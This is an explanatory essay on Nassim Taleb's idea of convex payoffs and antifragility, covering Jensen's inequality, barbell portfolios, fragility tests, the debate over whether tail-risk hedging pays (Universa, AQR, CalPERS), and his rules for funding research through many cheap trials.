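# Convexity and asymmetric payoffs: Taleb's rule of limited downside and open upside

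## What is a convex payoff, and what does Taleb's rule say to do?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, advises people to seek exposures that gain more from favourable shocks than they lose from unfavourable ones. An investor following this advice would hold mostly safe assets and a few very risky ones, and a laboratory would run many cheap trials. Taleb's best-known account of the idea is *Antifragile* (2012). He coined the title word to describe things that benefit from variability without being exposed to large losses from it.

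The mathematics of convexity is older than Taleb. A payoff function gives the gain or loss for each possible outcome of an uncertain event. It is convex if a favourable change adds more than an equal unfavourable change takes away, and concave if it adds less. On a graph, a convex function looks like a smile and a concave one like a frown. Whether Taleb's rule is good advice depends on how much a convex payoff costs and whether its downside is really limited.

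### Options and premiums

The simplest convex payoff is an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something (a call) or sell it (a put) at a fixed price, called the strike. Suppose an event yields +10 or −10 with equal odds. Someone who must accept either result averages 0. Someone who can refuse the bad result gets 10 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 5. If the swings widen to +20 or −20, the first person still averages 0, but the second averages 10. The wider swings double the value of the right to refuse, even though the event is no more favourable than before.

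Rights like this usually have a price, called the premium. If the right to discard a loss costs 6, the gamble on ±10 loses 1 on average, while the gamble on ±20 gains 4. The buyer never loses more than 6, but loses the full 6 half the time. A seller who expects swings of 20 will charge at least 10, which removes the buyer's advantage. The buyer therefore comes out ahead on average only if outcomes vary more than the seller allowed for.

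The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a more practical example in his review of *Antifragile* on Astral Codex Ten. Oil costs $10, and an option to buy it at $10 next year costs $1. If the price can move 20% either way, the option holder stands to gain or lose $1. If it can move 1,000% either way, the holder still risks only $1 but could gain $99. However, the example keeps the option's price at $1 in both cases, whereas an oil trader would charge more for it when the oil price is more volatile.

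### Jensen's inequality

In 1906 the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published the general result. For any convex function f and any uncertain quantity X,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]),

where E stands for the average over all outcomes. The average of the payoffs is at least as large as the payoff of the average. The right to discard a loss is the function f(x) = max(x, 0). The average outcome is 0 and f(0) = 0, yet the average payoff is 5 or 10. Taleb (2012), in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, applies the inequality to exactly this function and calls the gap between the two sides the "convexity bias". It is the benefit of variability.

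In *Antifragility*, Taleb (2011) gives another example, a bet that pays the square of the number rolled on a die. The average roll is 3.5, and 3.5 squared is 12.25, but the average of the squares is about 15.17. The gap of about 2.92 equals the variance of the roll. For other smooth payoffs f of an uncertain quantity X, the gap is roughly half the curvature times the variance, ½f″(E[X])·Var(X), as long as the variation is small. The gap therefore widens when the payoff curves more sharply or X varies more.

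When a payoff is concave, variation lowers the average payoff. Taleb's example is a grandmother who spends either two hours at 70 °F, or one hour at 0 °F and one at 140 °F. The average temperature is the same, but the extremes are worse for her health.

Jensen's inequality compares the same payoff under more and less variation. It does not imply that a convex payoff beats some other investment or earns back its premium.

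### From the trading desk to *Antifragile*

Taleb traces explicit knowledge of these properties to around 1900, crediting Jensen and the French mathematician Louis Bachelier, whose *Théorie de la spéculation* (1900) treated market speculation mathematically. Traders later named the properties, and *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2023) defines the two that matter here. A position is "long gamma" if its value is convex in the price of the underlying security, meaning that the second derivative is positive. It is "long vega" if its value rises when that price becomes more volatile. Taleb and West write that many things outside finance benefit from volatility, but only finance had words for it. They add that these sensitivities are local, because most financial payoffs are convex over some range and then become linear or concave.

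By his own account, Taleb spent most of his adult life trading options. He wrote a technical manual on managing them, *Dynamic Hedging* (1997), and from 1999 to 2005 he ran a hedge fund, Empirica Capital, that sought to profit from rare shocks. His books for general readers, which he groups under the title *Incerto*, began with *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) and *The Black Swan* (2007), which is about rare, consequential events that people fail to foresee. Taleb (2013) opened a Stanford talk, *How Things Gain from Disorder*, with the daily variation of an option portfolio over 57 years. He used it to explain heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare extreme outcomes make up much of the total.

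### The rule and the barbell

In *Antifragile*, Taleb states the rule as "Clip your downside, protect yourself from extreme harm" (quoted in Value Investing World's *Nassim Taleb and barbells*, 2013). The upside can then take care of itself. In the 2012 essay, he points out that errors also crash planes and bring down buildings, so trial and error helps only where the errors are small and the possible gains are large.

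Taleb's standard way of building such an exposure is the barbell: a portfolio of mostly very safe holdings plus a small share of very risky ones, with nothing in between. An investor with $100,000 might keep $90,000 in cash and put $10,000 in the riskiest securities available. If those securities all go to zero, the investor still has $90,000, and if they rise tenfold, the total is $190,000. Taleb objects to putting the whole sum in "medium" risk because somebody has to calculate how risky medium is, and he thinks that calculation is hopeless for rare events. An investor who gets it wrong can lose everything, whereas the barbell limits the loss to $10,000 without relying on the calculation.

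The ceiling on losses holds only if the safe part keeps its value, and Taleb's own wording includes the condition "assuming you are protected from inflation". With 5% inflation, $90,000 in cash buys after a year what about $85,700 bought at the start, so the worst loss is 14%, not 10%. *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (Geman, Geman and Taleb, 2014) states the assumption formally. Someone with 80% of a portfolio in the numéraire, the asset that serves as the unit of account, cannot lose more than 20% under any model of returns, because the paper does not count fluctuations in the numéraire as risk. This limit holds by definition, and it does not cover losses from a failed currency or bank.

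The ceiling on losses also applies only to a single round. An investor who tops the risky share back up to a tenth each year, and loses it each year, has about $35,000 of the original $100,000 after ten years. Taleb answers worries about return by saying that the barbell is insurance of survival, and that people don't ask what their house insurance yields. The analogy is fair up to a point, but people do compare house insurance premiums, so the barbell's cost still matters.

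Geman and colleagues also offer a more theoretical case for the barbell. They suppose an investor can control only how often returns fall below some floor and how bad they are on average when they do. They then choose the distribution with maximum entropy, which is the one that assumes the least beyond those constraints. If the average return is also fixed, this distribution consists of two exponential curves back to back at the floor, with losses tightly controlled below it and maximum uncertainty above it. This derivation produces the barbell's shape but gives no reason to expect a profit. They also show that if returns follow a bell curve, the two limits on losses determine the average return, which is positive only if the investor accepts a large enough shortfall. They call this a "no free lunch" inequality.

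### Fragile, robust, antifragile

Taleb and Raphael Douady, a mathematician at the French research organisation CNRS, defined the idea mathematically in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012). They sort all payoffs into four types by the weight of their two tails.

| Type | Tail of losses | Tail of gains | Shape of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, with open upside | heavy | heavy | concave for losses, convex for gains |
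| Fragile, without it | heavy | thin | concave |
| Robust | thin | thin | convex for losses, concave for gains |
| Antifragile | thin | heavy | convex |

Casual users of the rule get the top row wrong. A trader who sells a put and spends the premium on a call pays nothing to open the position and gains enormously if the market soars, but the put can wipe the trader out if the market collapses. Taleb and Douady therefore class the position as fragile, though anybody who looks only at the upside will take it for antifragile. They say that no single number can measure antifragility, because it needs both a convex response to good shocks and, separately, an absence of fragility in the left tail.

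Taleb defines the antifragile inconsistently. In the 2012 essay he calls it "the exact opposite of the fragile", but in the paper with Douady it is "not the simple opposite". The paper's stricter definition is better because only it rules out the trader with the put.

Fragility itself they define as the sensitivity of large losses to dispersion. Choose a centre, say the expected result, and a threshold K well below it, where something breaks. Let s be the average distance by which outcomes fall short of the centre, counting zero when they don't. Let ξ be the part of that average that comes from outcomes below K. Fragility at K is

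V(K) = ∂ξ/∂s,

the rate at which disasters grow when ordinary downward scatter grows. With a bell curve and K at two standard deviations below the centre, 10% more dispersion raises ξ by 56%. With K at four standard deviations ξ starts out far smaller, but the same 10% more than quadruples it. A modest mistake about everyday variation thus becomes a very large one about catastrophe.

Taleb (2012) links fragility to curvature in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter of the book. He retells a story about a king who has sworn to crush his son with a great stone and keeps his oath by having the stone broken up and the boy pelted with the pieces. Taleb argues that for anything fragile that is still intact, harm must grow faster than the size of the blow, because small shocks are so common that whatever they could wear down has already gone. If a one-millimetre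 hop did a proportional share of the damage of a thirty-foot fall, a person would die within hours from walking about and touching things.

Taleb and Douady prove a version of this for a source of randomness and a response that is concave in the region of losses and straight elsewhere. The result is more fragile than its source if the threshold K lies far enough out (beyond about 1.6 standard deviations for a bell curve). One can therefore look for fragility in the shape of the response without knowing the probabilities.

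### A test for curvature

The test compares the average of two displaced results with the result in the middle:

[f(x + d) + f(x − d)]/2 − f(x).

For a payoff, a positive answer indicates convexity over that range and a negative one indicates concavity. Suppose a road delays drivers by 10 minutes in normal traffic, by 8 minutes with a tenth fewer cars and by 25 minutes with a tenth more. The average of 8 and 25 is 16.5, which is 6.5 more than 10. Longer delays are worse, so as a payoff the answer is −6.5, and the road is fragile to variation in traffic. A planner who uses the average number of cars will predict a 10-minute delay, but if traffic alternates evenly between the lighter and heavier levels, the average delay will be 16.5 minutes.

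Taleb and Douady apply the same arithmetic to a government that expects 9% unemployment and so a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion and at 10% it would be 550 billion, an average of 312.5 billion. Treating unemployment as a known number hides 112.5 billion of expected deficit. For a bank that has passed a stress test with the stock market down 15%, they would ask for the figures at 10% and 20% as well, and worry if the extra loss at 20% exceeds the relief at 10%. Their example of a pass that meant nothing is Dexia, which got into financial distress days after one. (In their final recipe they divide the average by the middle value instead of subtracting, which gives 1.65 for the road.)

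The test is easy to run, but it has limitations, some of which Taleb and Douady list. Fragility depends on the threshold, so one exposure can be more fragile than another at a mild K and much less so at an extreme one. The test also misses any variable left out of the model and any sharp deterioration beyond the range tested. A road with delays of 9, 10 and 11 minutes scores zero, but could still jam completely with a fifth more cars. Taleb and Douady recommend widening d for this reason, though any choice of d leaves larger changes untested. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda that tries to design for antifragility, includes this limit in its definition of the term. It reasons that a large enough shock exhausts any finite buffer, so a claim of antifragility always applies to a stated interval and kind of shock.

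The test also leaves out fixed costs, which cancel out of the formula, so it detects curvature but can't show whether the curvature is worth its price. For anyone spending money, this may be the most important omission. For example, if the right to discard a loss of 10 has a premium of 6, the results are +4 and −6 around a middle value of −6. The test returns 5, as it would if the right were free, even though the buyer loses 1 on average.

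### The dispute over the word

Critics have mostly objected to the term "antifragile" rather than the mathematics. Eric Falkenstein, who writes about finance, argued in Falkenblog's *Taleb Mishandles Fragility* (2012) that the book comes down to the claim that being long gamma is good, and that gamma always has a price. In Falkenblog (2019), he added that Taleb defines antifragility as option-like convexity, but the examples readers repeat, such as immune systems, unstructured play for children and bones that strengthen under load, show resilience or hormesis, the strengthening of an organism by mild doses of something harmful in large ones. He called this a "bait-and-switch". Alexander similarly asks whether options, evolution and exercise have anything in common or are each antifragile for different reasons. The economist Arnold Kling, in *What is fragile?*, wants a definition other than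 "I'll know it when Nassim Taleb sees it."

Michael Shermer reviewed Taleb's *Antifragile* in *Nature*, and Taleb replied there, in *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, that Shermer had mischaracterised the concept. Fragility is a concave response to a stressor and antifragility a convex one. Taleb wrote that the relation between convexity and sensitivity to disorder is mathematical and does not derive from empirical data.

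Whether bones or city-states fit this definition is an empirical matter. In the 2011 piece, Taleb lists hormesis, long option positions, oral tradition and bohemians as antifragile, but shows a curve for none of them. Some of them might fit. In the draft chapter, a weightlifter gains more from lifting a hundred pounds once than fifty pounds twice, up to a point, and over that range the response would be convex. But a dose that helps in moderation and harms in excess has a best level, and around that level the response is concave, so varying the dose makes things worse. Taleb also concedes that evolution makes the surviving group stronger through the deaths of individuals.

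*Beyond Resilience* (2026), a paper on the cybersecurity of infrastructure, tries to repair the definition of "antifragile" by requiring both a convex response and a system that performs better after a disruption than before it. This definition fits a muscle, or a security team that learns from an attack, but it hardly fits an option, which pays its holder and then expires. "Antifragile" seems to cover at least two properties, having a payoff that gains from variation and improving under stress, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The rule of limited downside and open upside depends on the first.

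Alexander's other objection, which does bear on the payoff, is that the book makes sense as advice only if people systematically underprice antifragility. He could not find where Taleb argues that they do. Taleb's closest answer is that options in nature and technical innovation are free, unlike financial options, which a seller charges for. His favourite example is Thales, the Greek philosopher who in Aristotle's story secured the use of presses cheaply before a bumper harvest and then rented them out at a high price. Falkenstein replies that this works only if the owners put no value on a possible shortage, and that owners have since learned to charge for it.

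## Does buying protection against market crashes pay?

The market for crash protection is a good place to check whether convex payoffs are ever cheap, because it has decades of recorded prices. An investor who owns stocks and fears a crash can buy an out-of-the-money put on a stock index, which pays only if the index falls well below today's level. Investors call this tail hedging. Puts expire, so the investor has to keep buying new ones to stay protected.

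Buyers of crash protection have lost money on average, and the usual explanation is that they pay for more volatility than occurs. An option's "implied" volatility is the level of volatility that would make its price fair. The VIX index estimates implied volatility for the S&P 500 over the next 30 days. The finance blogger Dubach reports in *Long Volatility Premium* that the VIX averaged 19.3% from 1990 to 2018, while the volatility that followed averaged 15.1%. The price of a put struck near the current index level is roughly proportional to implied volatility, so its buyers paid about 28% too much. Traders call the gap the volatility risk premium. Swedroe, who writes about investing, thinks it will last because people willingly overpay for protection against disasters such as a house fire or a market collapse.

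### Ilmanen's survey and Taleb's objections

Ilmanen (2012), in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, surveyed many markets and found "unambiguous" evidence that selling financial insurance and lottery-like investments had made money over the long run and that buying them had done poorly. He attributed this to investors liking a small chance of a large gain enough to overpay for it. Ilmanen works at AQR Capital Management, an asset manager that sells a rival form of protection.

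Taleb replied in the *Financial Analysts Journal*'s *Letters to the Editor* (2013), signing as a member of Universa Investments, which sells tail hedges. He complained mainly that Ilmanen had left out the crash of 1987. By Taleb's figures, an option 12 standard deviations from the current price returns 5,000 times the value it loses each day if a move of that size occurs, enough to pay for about 20 years of holding it. For an option 20 standard deviations away, the multiple is 230,000, and he said nobody should call selling it safe without more than 2,000 years of crash-free data.

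A later episode supports Taleb on this. According to *Shorting Volatility* (2025), one note that bet against volatility returned over 1,000% from 2010 to 2017, then lost more than 90% in February 2018. Investors who had held it since 2010 ended up roughly where they started. A study ending in 2017 would have missed that loss.

Taleb also objected to using the VIX to price rare events, because it is dominated by options struck near the current price, which respond mainly to ordinary volatility. If implied volatility quadruples, the value of those options quadruples, but an option struck 10 standard deviations away becomes worth 143 times as much, and one struck 15 away about 3,300 times as much. A seller of these distant options can therefore go bankrupt before any crash reaches the strike price. Taleb's example is the speculator Victor Niederhoffer, whose fund failed when implied volatility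 jumped, although the options that ruined it expired worthless weeks later.

His third point was Jensen's inequality again. The payoff on a VIX position is close to the square of volatility. Suppose someone pays for 10% volatility in each of two periods and gets 4% and then 15%. The average is only 9.5%, which looks like a loss, but the average square is 120.5, against the 100 paid for. The correction is real but probably doesn't close the historical gap. For the squares to make up the difference between 15.1 and 19.3, realised volatility would have needed a standard deviation of at least 12 points, which is large relative to its average of about 15.

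Ilmanen answered that he had never recommended selling insurance. He had found that selling it paid over long periods but lost heavily in bad times, and that gains in those times were the real benefit of the strategies Taleb favoured. He added that standard theory predicts the long-run profit from selling, because an asset that pays out in bad times is worth more to its owner, who should accept a lower return on it. He thought Taleb was "highly certain" of things that were at best plausible speculation.

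The two positions are closer than they seem. Taleb agreed in the same letter that options struck near the current price are "patently expensive", and said he used to sell them. The remaining dispute is over far out-of-the-money puts. Taleb's argument that a few decades of data can't show these puts are overpriced would also mean that the data can't show they are cheap.

### Judging the hedge with the portfolio

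Taleb and Mark Spitznagel, Universa's founder, also make an argument that doesn't depend on the puts being cheap. They told Segal (2020), in *Nassim Taleb — and Universa — Versus the World*, that a hedge should be judged by its effect on the wealth of an investor who also owns the stocks. Large losses do disproportionate damage to compound growth, since a portfolio that halves must then double to recover. A hedge that loses money by itself could therefore still leave its owner richer.

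An invented example shows that this can happen. Suppose stocks gain 15% in four years out of five and lose 45% in the other. A hedge costs some percentage points of the portfolio every year and pays 30 points in the crash year.

| Portfolio | Each good year | Crash year | Average year | 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks only | +15% | −45% | 3.0% | 0.96 |
| Stocks, hedge costing 6.5 points | +8.5% | −21.5% | 2.5% | 1.09 |
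| Stocks, hedge costing 8 points | +7% | −23% | 1.0% | 1.01 |
| Half stocks, half cash at zero interest | +7.5% | −22.5% | 1.5% | 1.03 |

At 6.5 points a year, the hedge costs 32.5 points over the five years and pays back 30. It lowers the average return, but the investor ends with 1.09 times the starting wealth instead of 0.96. So Spitznagel is right that a hedge that loses money on its own can raise final wealth.

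However, holding cash also reduces losses in a crash, and cash has no premium. If the hedge cost 7.5 points, the hedged portfolio would have exactly the same return each year as the half-cash one. If it cost more, the investor would do better to own fewer stocks. A hedge costing 8 points still beats stocks alone, which is the comparison that sellers of hedges tend to show, but it does worse than the half-cash portfolio.

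How often crashes happen matters just as much. If the same crash happened once in ten years, 1 invested in stocks alone would grow to 1.93, and the hedge costing 6.5 points would reduce that to 1.64.

Nicolas Rabener of the research firm FactorResearch compared actual tail-risk funds with cash-like assets from 2007 to 2020. He found similar ratios of return to risk and similar drawdowns (falls from a peak), as Potter, Peterseil and Galouchko reported in *An AQR warning and a 3,612% return* (2020).

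### Puts against trend following

AQR prefers trend following, which means buying assets whose prices have been rising and selling those whose prices have been falling. Its *Tail Risk Hedging* (2020) compares this with buying index puts. Over about 35 years of option data, out-of-the-money puts lost money in every decade, even though the period includes the crashes of 1987, 2008 and 2020, according to a passage quoted in The Irrelevant Investor's *How to Protect Your Portfolio*. Trend following made money over the long run, though it protected less reliably in sudden falls.

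Speed is the main difference between the two. Dubach reports that AQR's put strategies made more than 42% in a month during the Covid crash of early 2020. In 2022, stocks fell gradually while central banks raised interest rates. AQR wrote that year in *Should Your Portfolio Protection Work Fast or Slow?* that the gains on option strategies had often been disappointingly small, while trend following had generally done very well.

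Short-dated puts can fail to protect against a slow decline because each new put's strike is set from the latest, lower price. If stocks fall 2% every month, they lose more than a fifth of their value in a year, but a one-month put struck 5% below the market never pays. Trend following handles slow declines better than sudden drops. Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji (2026), in *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following*, model the trend follower's signal as a running sum of past returns, with older returns counting for less. Suppose a return's weight halves every three months and stocks have been rising steadily at 15% a year. By their formulas, a sudden drop of less than about 5% leaves the follower still holding stocks. After a bigger drop, the follower sells, but has already taken the loss. If stocks instead start falling at a steady 30% a year, the signal turns negative after seven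 or eight weeks, when stocks have lost about 4%.

AQR argues that slow declines matter more to long-term investors. It had earlier studied bad periods lasting from a week to ten years and found that puts outperformed in the short ones but lagged in those longer than about three years. AQR sells trend following, so the conclusion suits its business.

The economist Michael Edesess objected in Advisor Perspectives that AQR had tested the wrong puts. AQR's main strategy used one-month puts struck 5% below the market, and its checks used puts struck no more than 20% below. Edesess concluded that Taleb was right after running his own test on prices from 2006 to May 2020. He put 3.33% of a portfolio each year into two-year puts struck about 60% below the market and the rest into the S&P 500. The hedged portfolio returned 9.4% a year, against 8.2% for the index and 7.0% for a mix of 60% stocks and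 40% bonds.

Edesess's numbers are weaker support for buying protection than they first appear. If the test stops at the end of 2019, the hedged portfolio made 8.9% and the index 9.1%, so the whole advantage over stocks came from the 2020 crash. He also chose these puts partly because the one bought in 2020 would have matched Universa's reported return, so he already knew they had paid off. He warned that they may trade so thinly that wider use would push up the price. Still, his hedged portfolio beat the stock-and-bond mix even without 2020, and AQR's tests don't cover puts with strike prices this far below the market.

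### Universa's 3,612%

In April 2020 Universa told clients that its fund had returned 3,612% in March and 4,144% since January, according to Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020). The letter also included a table for a portfolio with 3.33% in Universa and the rest in the S&P 500. The 3,612% can't be the return on that 3.33% holding, though news stories often quoted the two figures together. Such a return would have added 120% to the portfolio. The portfolio gained 0.4% in March, while the index lost 12.4%, according to the letter as quoted in Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy You'd Be Sleeping at Night*.

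Simple weighting implies that the 3.33% holding earned about 370% that month, enough to offset the entire loss on the stocks. The larger number is a return on "required invested capital", the money needed to open the positions. To produce the same gain, that capital must have been about 0.34% of the portfolio, a tenth of the stated weighting.

Edesess cites an analogy from Aaron Brown, a former risk manager. If a $250,000 house burns down in a month when the owner paid a $100 insurance premium, the "return" on that month's premium is 249,900%. That figure leaves out the loss of the house and the earlier premiums.

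The quarrel resumed in 2023, when Spitznagel wrote that a 2% holding in Universa had done as much for a portfolio as an annuity paying 114% a year. Boaz Weinstein, who runs a competing hedge at Saba Capital, attacked the method. For *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds*, Bloomberg asked eight current and former managers of tail-risk funds, and seven said they reported returns more conventionally. Universa's Brandon Yarckin defended the practice with the example of a client who hedges $1 billion with $5 million. After a 4,000% month, the client withdraws $200 million, then loses the remaining $5 million when the market rallies, and is $195 million ahead for the year. A conventional calculation that compounds within the year would show a loss.

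Yarckin has a point, and the portfolio figures are the fairer test. Universa reports that the hedged portfolio grew 11.5% a year from March 2008 to March 2020, compared with 7.9% for the index. The portfolio is hypothetical, though, and Universa tailors its hedges to each client. Universa's fund was also unusual among tail-risk funds. In the letter's same 3.33% test with an index of those funds, the portfolio lost 11.4% in March 2020, which implies that the average fund gained only about 18%.

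### The hedge that CalPERS cancelled

CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund, began buying tail hedges in August 2017. Its new investment chief, Ben Meng, gave notice in October 2019 to Universa, which ran one of the hedges, and that position was gone by January 2020. Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020) estimated that the Universa hedge would have paid more than $1 billion in the 2020 crash. CalPERS kept a second hedge, from LongTail Alpha, until 31 March and made several hundred million dollars on it.

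Meng defended himself at CalPERS's *Investment Committee Open Session* (2020), citing Ilmanen's survey. He said the hedges cost too much and could not grow large enough to matter to a fund of that size. He also said CalPERS had better protection in long-term Treasury bonds and "factor-weighted" stocks (probably steadier ones), which offset $11 billion of losses between 21 February and 23 March. He would have cancelled the hedges even if he had known the crash was coming, he said, because betting directly against stocks would then have been cheaper. The same would be true for anyone who knew a crash was coming, so this argument is little help in judging the hedge.

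Meng's point about scale is stronger. Universa's hedge protected about $5 billion of CalPERS's $200 billion in public stocks, and the planned increases would have raised the protected share to only about a tenth, according to Segal. Naked Capitalism's *Universa Debunks CalPERS' Defense of $1 Billion Tail Hedge Miss* (2020), which is fiercely hostile to Meng, concedes that Universa can hedge only so much without driving up option prices. It still argues that CalPERS should have hedged as much as it could.

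Taleb replied that the alternatives had probably cost about $30 billion the year before by lagging behind rising stocks. That looks far too high, because the two holdings were meant to make up a quarter of a $350 billion fund. They would have had to trail ordinary stocks by about 34 percentage points in a year, even though more than half of the money in them was in stocks. Meng said they had gained $2 billion in relative value in the year to June 2019.

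Ron Lagnado, who ran the hedge at CalPERS before he joined Universa, wrote Universa's formal answer to CalPERS. He argued that diversifying into bonds had cost pension funds more than the hedge would have. The comparison with bonds is fair, but both sides were defending their own decisions.

They also disagreed about the price. Meng put the expected cost at 3–5% of the protected amount per year. A person who had heard Universa's pitch told Bloomberg it was about 1.7%, and Dean Curnutt, whose firm designs such hedges, said it could be 0.5%. Some of the difference may come from different strike prices. The missed payout was about 20% of the protected stocks. If a hedge with that payout costs 5% a year, it needs a crash like March 2020 every four years to break even. At 1.7% it needs one every 12 years, and at 0.5% every 40 years. The reported figures for what CalPERS actually paid don't settle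 the disagreement. Meng gave the cost as 0.07% of the whole fund for the year to June 2019, and Bloomberg gave it as 0.04%, or about $140 million.

Taleb and Cliff Asness, AQR's co-founder, fought over the same question on Twitter that May, mostly with insults. CAIA, an association of investment analysts, pointed out that Asness accepts nearly all investment returns have somewhat heavy tails. But he doubts that funds designed specifically to protect against crashes are worth what they cost.

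### Are puts still expensive?

In October 2025 Patrick Kazley of One River Asset Management argued that puts lose money "primarily (perhaps almost entirely)" because they contain a bet against stocks, in a passage quoted by the investment firm Alpha Architect. He was disputing the explanation that buyers overpay for volatility. A put that loses 30 cents when stocks gain a dollar contains a 30-cent bet against stocks, which usually loses because stocks usually rise. Kazley tested this on about 40 years of monthly puts struck 5% below the market, adding enough stock to cancel the bet. Adding the remaining volatility exposure to an investment in the market raised returns and made the worst fall smaller.

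Kazley is right to compare portfolios of equal risk, which is also why the half-cash portfolio matters in the five-year example. But his result depends on how he measures the bet against stocks. He caps the most extreme observations before estimating it because puts gain so much in crashes, and the cap affects how much of that gain he attributes to volatility. The returns are hypothetical and exclude fees, and an investor who wants full stock exposure as well as puts has to borrow. In contrast to Kazley, Barclays research that Dubach cites found that option buyers overpaid by about 3.5 points of volatility even after allowing for the market's direction. One River sells strategies that combine options with trend following.

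Buyers may be getting a better price now. In *The curious case of the missing volatility risk premium*, the volatility investor Capstone says the average short-term premium on the S&P 500 has fallen to zero since the pandemic. Will Bartlett, who runs the volatility firm Parallax, went further in Cboe's *The Long & Short of It* (2026). He said funds that sell options systematically had created an oversupply, so implied volatility was lower than the volatility that followed. Other specialists think the premium merely comes and goes. If Bartlett is right, hedging is cheaper than the long-run averages suggest, at least until sellers take a large loss and withdraw.

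Investors who buy a cheap hedge still have to sell it at the right moment. In *Volatility views*, Robby Knopp of the options dealer Optiver said that the market recovered too fast in August 2024 for many holders to collect their gains, whereas the longer swings of 2025 gave them time. Trend followers have had setbacks too. *Hedge funds gain again in June on record equities* (Knab, 2026) reported that the mostly trend-following funds known as CTAs fell in June 2026, while hedge funds as a whole gained 0.4%.

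Since nobody knows whether the next fall will be fast or slow, an investor might hold both puts and trend following. Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji, who works at the financial group Mirabaud, simulated this in July 2026 with 2,000 one-year paths of a market prone to sudden drops. An equal mix had a smaller average loss in the worst outcomes than either one alone. The simulation tested the mechanism and used no historical returns. They priced the puts from recent realised volatility, so their investor never pays the extra 4 points or so that real buyers paid from 1990 to 2018.

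## Can many cheap bets replace knowing which will succeed?

The buyer of an index put pays a seller for its convexity. Research might provide convex payoffs for less, because nobody sells discoveries in advance and so no seller can charge for the convexity. In his 2012 essay on convexity, Taleb argues that a laboratory whose failed experiments cost little can profit from uncertainty without knowing which experiment will work.

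Taleb's everyday example is hummus. A cook can't predict the taste of a new spice from its chemistry, so the cook adds some, tastes the result and keeps the change only if it is better. At worst, the cook spoils a spoonful. Taleb's more serious example is the search for the first antimicrobial drugs, in which Gerhard Domagk and others tried dyes without much understanding of the biology. Taleb credits such successes to the freedom to select among the results rather than to luck, which gives no lasting gain on its own.

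He draws seven rules from this:

1. Improve the payoff before the forecast, mainly by making each trial cheaper.
2. Split the money equally over as many trials as possible.
3. Make short plans with frequent exits, and lock in each gain before the next attempt.
4. Back people who change course well, rather than plans that look good on paper.
5. Expect theory to come out of practice more often than the reverse (he exempts physics).
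6. Look for simple solutions. Suitcases got wheels at least five thousand years after the wheel's invention.
7. Pay for negative results and keep a record of them, because they narrow the search.

The rules about splitting money and making short plans are partly mathematical claims, so they are easy to check.

### Splitting the money

If each trial has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent trials have a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Splitting the money therefore works if the aim is to avoid missing the winner. Taleb also claims that a large exposure to one trial has a "lower expected return than a portfolio of small trials", but this is true only under a further condition.

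Suppose each trial independently has a 1% chance of returning 200 times the stake. A funder with $100 can put it all into one trial or put $1 into each of 100. The expected return is $200 either way, but splitting the money cuts the standard deviation to a tenth, which is a good reason to do it.

Suppose instead that the return grows only with the square root of the stake, so that $100 buys ten times the result of $1. The 100 small trials then produce ten times as much on average as the single large one. In general, if results grow as the stake to the power b, splitting a budget N ways multiplies the expected total by N^(1−b). Splitting therefore raises the expected total if b is below 1 and lowers it if b is above 1, as with a telescope, which is useless half-built. So Taleb's rule needs a payoff that is convex in the uncertain result but concave in the money spent, and his essay defends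 only the convexity.

Taleb's argument is strongest when only the best result of a search counts and spending more on a trial doesn't improve it. More trials then raise the expected best result, and they raise it much faster when the distribution has a heavy tail. If results follow a bell curve, going from 10 trials to 1,000 moves the expected best from about 1.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If the tail is heavy enough that a result twice as large is a quarter as likely, the same increase in trials makes the expected best about ten times as large.

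Heavy tails also make small portfolios unreliable. Taleb suggests that one trial in 1,000 can supply half of the total gain. A funder who backs 100 trials has about a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand winner. In Taleb's own copy of the essay, splitting funds equally across trials "is optimal", while the wording in the published version is "almost always best". Even the softer wording is too strong unless putting more money into a trial brings diminishing returns.

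### Short options in a row

Taleb writes that five successive one-year options are "vastly more valuable" than one five-year option. By a standard approximation, an option struck at the current price is worth 0.4 × volatility × √years, as a share of that price. With volatility of 20%, a one-year option is worth 8% of the price and five of them 40%, while a five-year option is worth about 18%. The five one-year options are worth √5, or about 2.2, times as much as the five-year option at any volatility.

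The advantage comes from resetting the strike every year. Suppose a price starts at 100, then moves up 20, down 20, up 20, down 20 and up 20. The one-year options pay 20 in each of the three good years, or 60 in total, while the five-year option pays only the net gain of 20. If the price had climbed by 4 every year, both would have paid 20. The one-year options are worth more because they pay out gains that later reverse. In a market they would also cost 2.2 times as much, so they would be no bargain.

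A funder of research pays no such premium, but renewals still take researchers' time. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. At that rate, someone who had to reapply every year for five years would spend 580 hours on applications, even if all of them succeeded, compared with 116 hours for a single five-year grant. A five-year grant that the funder can stop each year would offer the same exits with less paperwork.

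### The lottery-ticket objection

Critics told Taleb that his proposal amounts to buying lottery tickets, which on average return less than they cost. He replied that lotteries are an artificial case, because people design them, sell the tickets and fix the largest prize in advance. He wrote that the payoff from research has no known upper limit, and that research is literally a "free option".

The reply removes one reason to expect a loss, since no seller has set the price to take the profit. But it doesn't give a reason to expect a gain, because a prize with no upper limit can still be too rare to cover the cost of all the attempts.

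Some attempts are very expensive. In 2018 Hurford and Davis of the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that developing a typical vaccine costs between $460 million and $1.9 billion. They estimated $24.5 billion for an HIV vaccine, which nobody had yet produced. Starting eight Ebola vaccine candidates cost about $1.5 billion, or nearly $190 million each. Few funders can afford 100 attempts at that price.

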